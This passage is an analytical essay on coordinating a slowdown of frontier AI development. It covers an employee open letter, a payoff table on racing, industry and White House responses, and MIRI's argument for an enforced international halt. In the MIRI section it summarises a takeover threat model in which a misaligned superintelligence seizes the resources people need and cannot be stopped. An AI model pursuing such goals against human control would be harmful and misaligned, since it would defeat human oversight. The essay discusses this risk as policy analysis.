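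In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures on the letter and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, signed it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree on much else and that the letter doesn't call for a pause. The letter commits nobody to slowing down and makes only one request, to a government.

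Axios called the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma. That name fits only if each company would rather race no matter what the others do. The invented payoffs below show how one company might rate each outcome. Higher numbers are better.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **The company races** | 4 | 1 |

Racing earns each company one point more than slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. An agreement to slow down will fail unless someone punishes cheating. If racing alone were so dangerous that it was worth 2 instead of 4, each company would do best by copying the other. Neither would then have a reason to break the agreement, as long as each could check that the other had slowed down.

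The letter's request for tools makes most sense in the second case, where the main obstacle is mistrust. Some signatories seem to see the danger this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had, and concluded that people have to coordinate to survive. But a company that considers the danger smaller, or its rivals' products more threatening, may still be in the first case, where it would need a regulator with the power to punish it.

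In September, the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety asked frontier laboratories to work together, in a non-binding letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to control the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. About five weeks earlier, the employees had asked a government to make coordination possible, also in a non-binding letter.

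Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment, and Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right".

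Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had already held back a model. This shows that a company can delay a release by itself, but one delay is weak evidence of what Meta would do if stopping meant permanently falling behind its rivals.

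Anthropic and OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators, the one step that does not slow anyone down. These evaluators could supply some of the information the companies need to keep their other promises, such as how capable a company's unreleased models are and whether its safeguards work. Without that information, Anthropic can't know whether it has a significant lead, and OpenAI can't know whether a rival deserves its help.

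On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures might expose a careless company, but none of them in itself requires a company to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

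### MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI now wants governments to stop everyone from building a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can neither choose nor inspect the goals that modern AI systems acquire in training. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals differed from people's would take the resources people need to live, and people could not stop it, so its makers would not get a second attempt.

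Yudkowsky and Soares expect any company using present methods to fail, however careful it is, so they see no advantage in helping a careful one win. A promise to help a rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter, would be useless to them, and Anthropic's promise to pause would stop only one of the companies that could cause the catastrophe.

They therefore want an international agreement to monitor all large collections of AI chips. They suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They would also ban the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient. In their view, if a country insisted on building an unmonitored data centre, the other powers should be prepared to destroy it.

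MIRI has kept the most important part of its early view, that a single system could decide the future and that its builders would have to get it right the first time. But it no longer believes that one small group could succeed on everyone's behalf. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought unanimous restraint was impossible. He and Soares now propose that a few great powers force the rest to comply, so restraint would not have to be unanimous. Governments would also do the job that MIRI, after 2008, had planned to give to an AI capable of one "pivotal act".

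Public support for such a ban has grown. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. The signatories demanded much more than the AI companies' employees, who asked only for the ability to slow down.

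The most basic objection is to the certainty in the book's title. If everyone is sure to die whoever wins, a country gains nothing by racing alone, and governments that believed this would have no reason to cheat on a halt. A government that put the risk at 10% might well cheat if it thought winning would bring it wealth and military superiority. The halt would then need strict enforcement against countries that honestly disagreed about the danger. Christiano thought people would probably cope with powerful AI, and nobody has been able to test his forecast or the book's.

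Slowing down would also have large downsides. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. An agreement that included China would address the fear of losing the lead, but not the risk to the stock market.

Enforcement would become harder over time. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number to a third every year, eight chips would be enough after about nine years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved at roughly this rate in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research for this reason, but a ban on publication is harder to check than a ban on large data centres, and companies could keep making discoveries in private. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like method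 could run on a single graphics card, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers as well. An authority that could do that would have some of the powers that Bostrom feared in a permanent and repressive world government.
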